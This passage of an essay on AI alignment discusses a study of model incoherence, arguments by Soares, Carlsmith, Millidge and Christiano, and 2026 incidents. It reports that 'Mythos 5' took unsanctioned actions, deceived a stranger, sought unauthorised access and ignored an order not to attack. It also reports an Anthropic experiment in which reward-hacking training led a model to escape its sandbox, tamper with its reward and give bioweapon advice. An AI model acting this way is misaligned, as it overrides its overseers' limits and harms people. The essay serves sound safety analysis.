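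Suppose a program has to pass two tests. One agent always writes code that passes the first and fails the second. Another agent passes each test half the time. Both fail half the tests on average, but the first agent's incoherence is 0 because it always fails the same way, as though it had a slightly wrong goal. The second agent is unreliable. Its squared bias and variance are both 0.25 on each test, so its incoherence is 0.5.

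The researchers drew at least 30 answers to most questions from Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and open Qwen3 models with up to 32 billion parameters. The tasks included answering science questions, fixing faults in real software, and answering questions about a model's attitude to things such as being disconnected. In every setting, models were more incoherent on the problems that took them more reasoning or actions.

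Harder problems take longer, so difficulty could explain why longer attempts are more incoherent. To check, the researchers split the attempts at each problem into a shorter and a longer half. The longer half was still more incoherent, though about as accurate. Sonnet 4 gave a different response nearly every time it was asked about being disconnected.

Capability had a mixed effect. Larger Qwen3 models made more consistent mistakes on easy questions but less consistent ones on the hardest questions, though the second trend was noisy. Combining several attempts or giving a model more room to reason reduced incoherence. Hägele and colleagues expect future failures to resemble industrial accidents more often than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal.

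Soares expects the first powerful minds to be a mess, and models that change their answer about disconnection from one attempt to the next look a lot like that. He also expects a superintelligence to have settled its internal conflicts, but the study cannot test this because its models are weaker than the best ones of late 2026. The researchers did train small networks to imitate a program that minimises a simple mathematical function, and inconsistent error came to make up most of the networks' total error as they grew. This is mild evidence against Soares, but it comes from a toy problem.

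Another limitation, which matters for the July incident, is that the measure compares separate attempts and so cannot detect purpose within one of them. Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in 9 of 43 runs. If those were all attempts at the same task, and each run scored 1 for such an action and 0 otherwise, the total error would be 0.21, of which 0.17 would be variance, making incoherence 79 per cent. Yet in the worst run the model planned and sustained an attack over many steps. In AISI's replay with 16 corrections, where Mythos 5 attacked every time, its incoherence would be 0. An AI that tried to seize power in one run out of five would count as mostly incoherent but would still be dangerous.

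The study gives little direct support to either side on whether a simpler goal would help. Bias has no meaning without a target, so each multiple-choice question had one correct answer. The goals were therefore narrow, and the models were still incoherent. Longer and more difficult work increased the incoherence, and the strawberry task would be very long and difficult. If failures are random, a limited job does have one advantage, because people can often run it several times and compare the results, which they could not do with an AI they had put in charge of the future.

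### Drives that come apart from their targets

Soares and Yudkowsky's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* predicts a more systematic failure, by analogy with evolution. People evolved to like sweet things because sweet food supplied energy, but they also buy sucralose, which tastes sweet and supplies almost none. The book argues that training gives an AI similar drives, which match the intended target only while the AI has few options.

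One thought experiment imagines a chatbot called Mink, whose owners train it to delight its users. While Mink can only talk, it delights people by talking well. A superintelligent Mink could keep people drugged, or breed them to be easily pleased. If training had left it with a slightly different drive, it might prefer artificial conversation partners, which would take fewer resources to delight than people. Pleasing users is a much narrower goal than serving human values as a whole, but on this argument the narrower goal would not prevent the disaster.

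The 2026 incidents resemble the first half of this story. A strong drive to find the flag is harmless in a sealed network and makes a model good at its job, but on the open internet it led Mythos 5 to deceive a stranger. Mythos 5 was still looking for the flag, so the incidents do not yet show the second half, in which the AI turns out to want something its makers never had in mind.

Carlsmith's essay on human-like motivations, partly a reply to the book, accepts that an AI with strange motives could still be safe. He argues that to be safe, an AI has to reliably reject taking over in the situations it actually meets, but it does not need values that people would endorse if the AI pursued them without limit. Similarly, a person with very strange tastes in food is no danger to a grocer if they would never steal.

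"Do not seize power" is a much smaller target than human values, and it is narrow in some senses, since it takes few words to state and concerns one kind of act. It also leaves room for error on the side of caution. An AI that sometimes mistakes an innocent action for a power grab will refuse some useful work, but its makers can accept that. They can therefore forbid more than is strictly necessary, without deciding exactly how much each human value is worth.

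In other senses the target is broad. It applies in every situation for as long as the AI runs. It is also hard to check, since nobody can safely offer an AI a real chance to take over, and AISI's experiments show that newer models often recognise a staged test. The boundary is unclear, because an AI could take over through many small steps, each as minor as opening an account under a false name or borrowing someone's password. Mythos 5 deceived people and sought access that nobody had given it, though it was not trying to rule anyone. If the rule has to exclude steps like these, it becomes closer to "respect the limits that people set", which covers a large part of ordinary good conduct.

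The rule also has to hold almost without exception. Suppose an AI meets a million opportunities to take over, and its makers want less than a 1 per cent chance that it ever accepts one. If the opportunities are independent, the chance of it accepting any given one must be below about one in 100 million. Mythos 5 ignored a direct order not to attack in 3 cases out of 25. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because most models would probably refuse a takeover more reliably than a single act of hacking, and a strong tendency to refuse would apply to all the opportunities at once. But a flaw could also affect many opportunities at once, making an AI accept every one of a certain kind.

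Carlsmith's target is therefore easier to specify than human values, and an AI does not have to hit it as precisely, but the AI must keep to it under the conditions in which the 2026 models did worst. His advice against giving AIs ambitious long-term goals would reduce the pressure to break rules, but by less than it may seem. Mythos 5 was given only a short job, and it still acquired a reason to break the rules when it ran out of permitted ways to do it.

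### Whether good judgement carries over to conduct

In the 2024 essay *Alignment likely generalizes further than capabilities*, the researcher Beren Millidge predicted the opposite of Soares's sharp left turn. Millidge argues that judging whether an outcome is good is usually easier than bringing it about, and that models learn a great deal about human values from ordinary text. An AI in an unfamiliar situation should therefore be able to tell right from wrong before it can do anything drastic. If so, developers have little to fear from giving a capable AI a broad goal.

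AISI's replays support the part of this claim about judgement. Although the situation was new and the evidence was confusing, with a few corrections Mythos 5 usually gave the right answer about whether the attack was wrong. Its judgement carried over to the new situation about as well as its skill, but it still carried out the attack. Millidge's argument gives no strong reason to expect good judgement to prevent this, because an AI can know that an action is bad without that knowledge affecting what it does.

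In November 2026, Paul Christiano said at the Hinton Lectures in Toronto that there was a high risk of an AI takeover within three years, Forbes Australia reported. He is concerned that training rewards models for getting high scores rather than for helping people, and that models are learning to game the grading. A model that has learned this might judge an action well and still do whatever raises its score.

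Anthropic tested a version of this idea by deliberately training a large model on 80 tasks in which models had cheated or could have cheated, all drawn from the company's real training tasks. Earlier work had shown that learned cheating can spread into other misbehaviour. This model became strongly motivated to score well and was willing to do harm to achieve it. In simulations, it broke out of its sandbox (the sealed environment meant to contain it), attacked outside systems, tampered with its own reward and, to satisfy a grader, gave advice on making bioweapons. Neither the same model before this training nor the public Claude models that Anthropic tested behaved as badly.

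The experiment shows that rewarding high scores can produce the behaviour Christiano fears, but not that it caused the July incident. Anthropic had been trying to remove such tasks from its training. In the spring of 2026 it flagged more than 10 per cent of its training environments for faults ranging from cheating to broken tasks, and it admits that some flawed ones got through. It found no single cause for Mythos 5's biased reasoning. Such reasoning did not become more common during training, though it should have if the tasks directly rewarded it. More alignment training reduced it. AISI's researchers also suspect that training favours models whose reasoning permits them to finish the task, but they call their evidence indirect.

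If Christiano is right, narrow goals may be part of the problem. Developers train hardest on tasks they can score quickly, and these are mostly narrow, such as passing a set of tests or finding a flag. In each of the 80 tasks, a model could earn the score without doing the work. Training on a narrow task teaches a model to do that task if the test is sound, but if the test has loopholes, the model learns to get the score by any available means, and a more capable model finds more of the loopholes.
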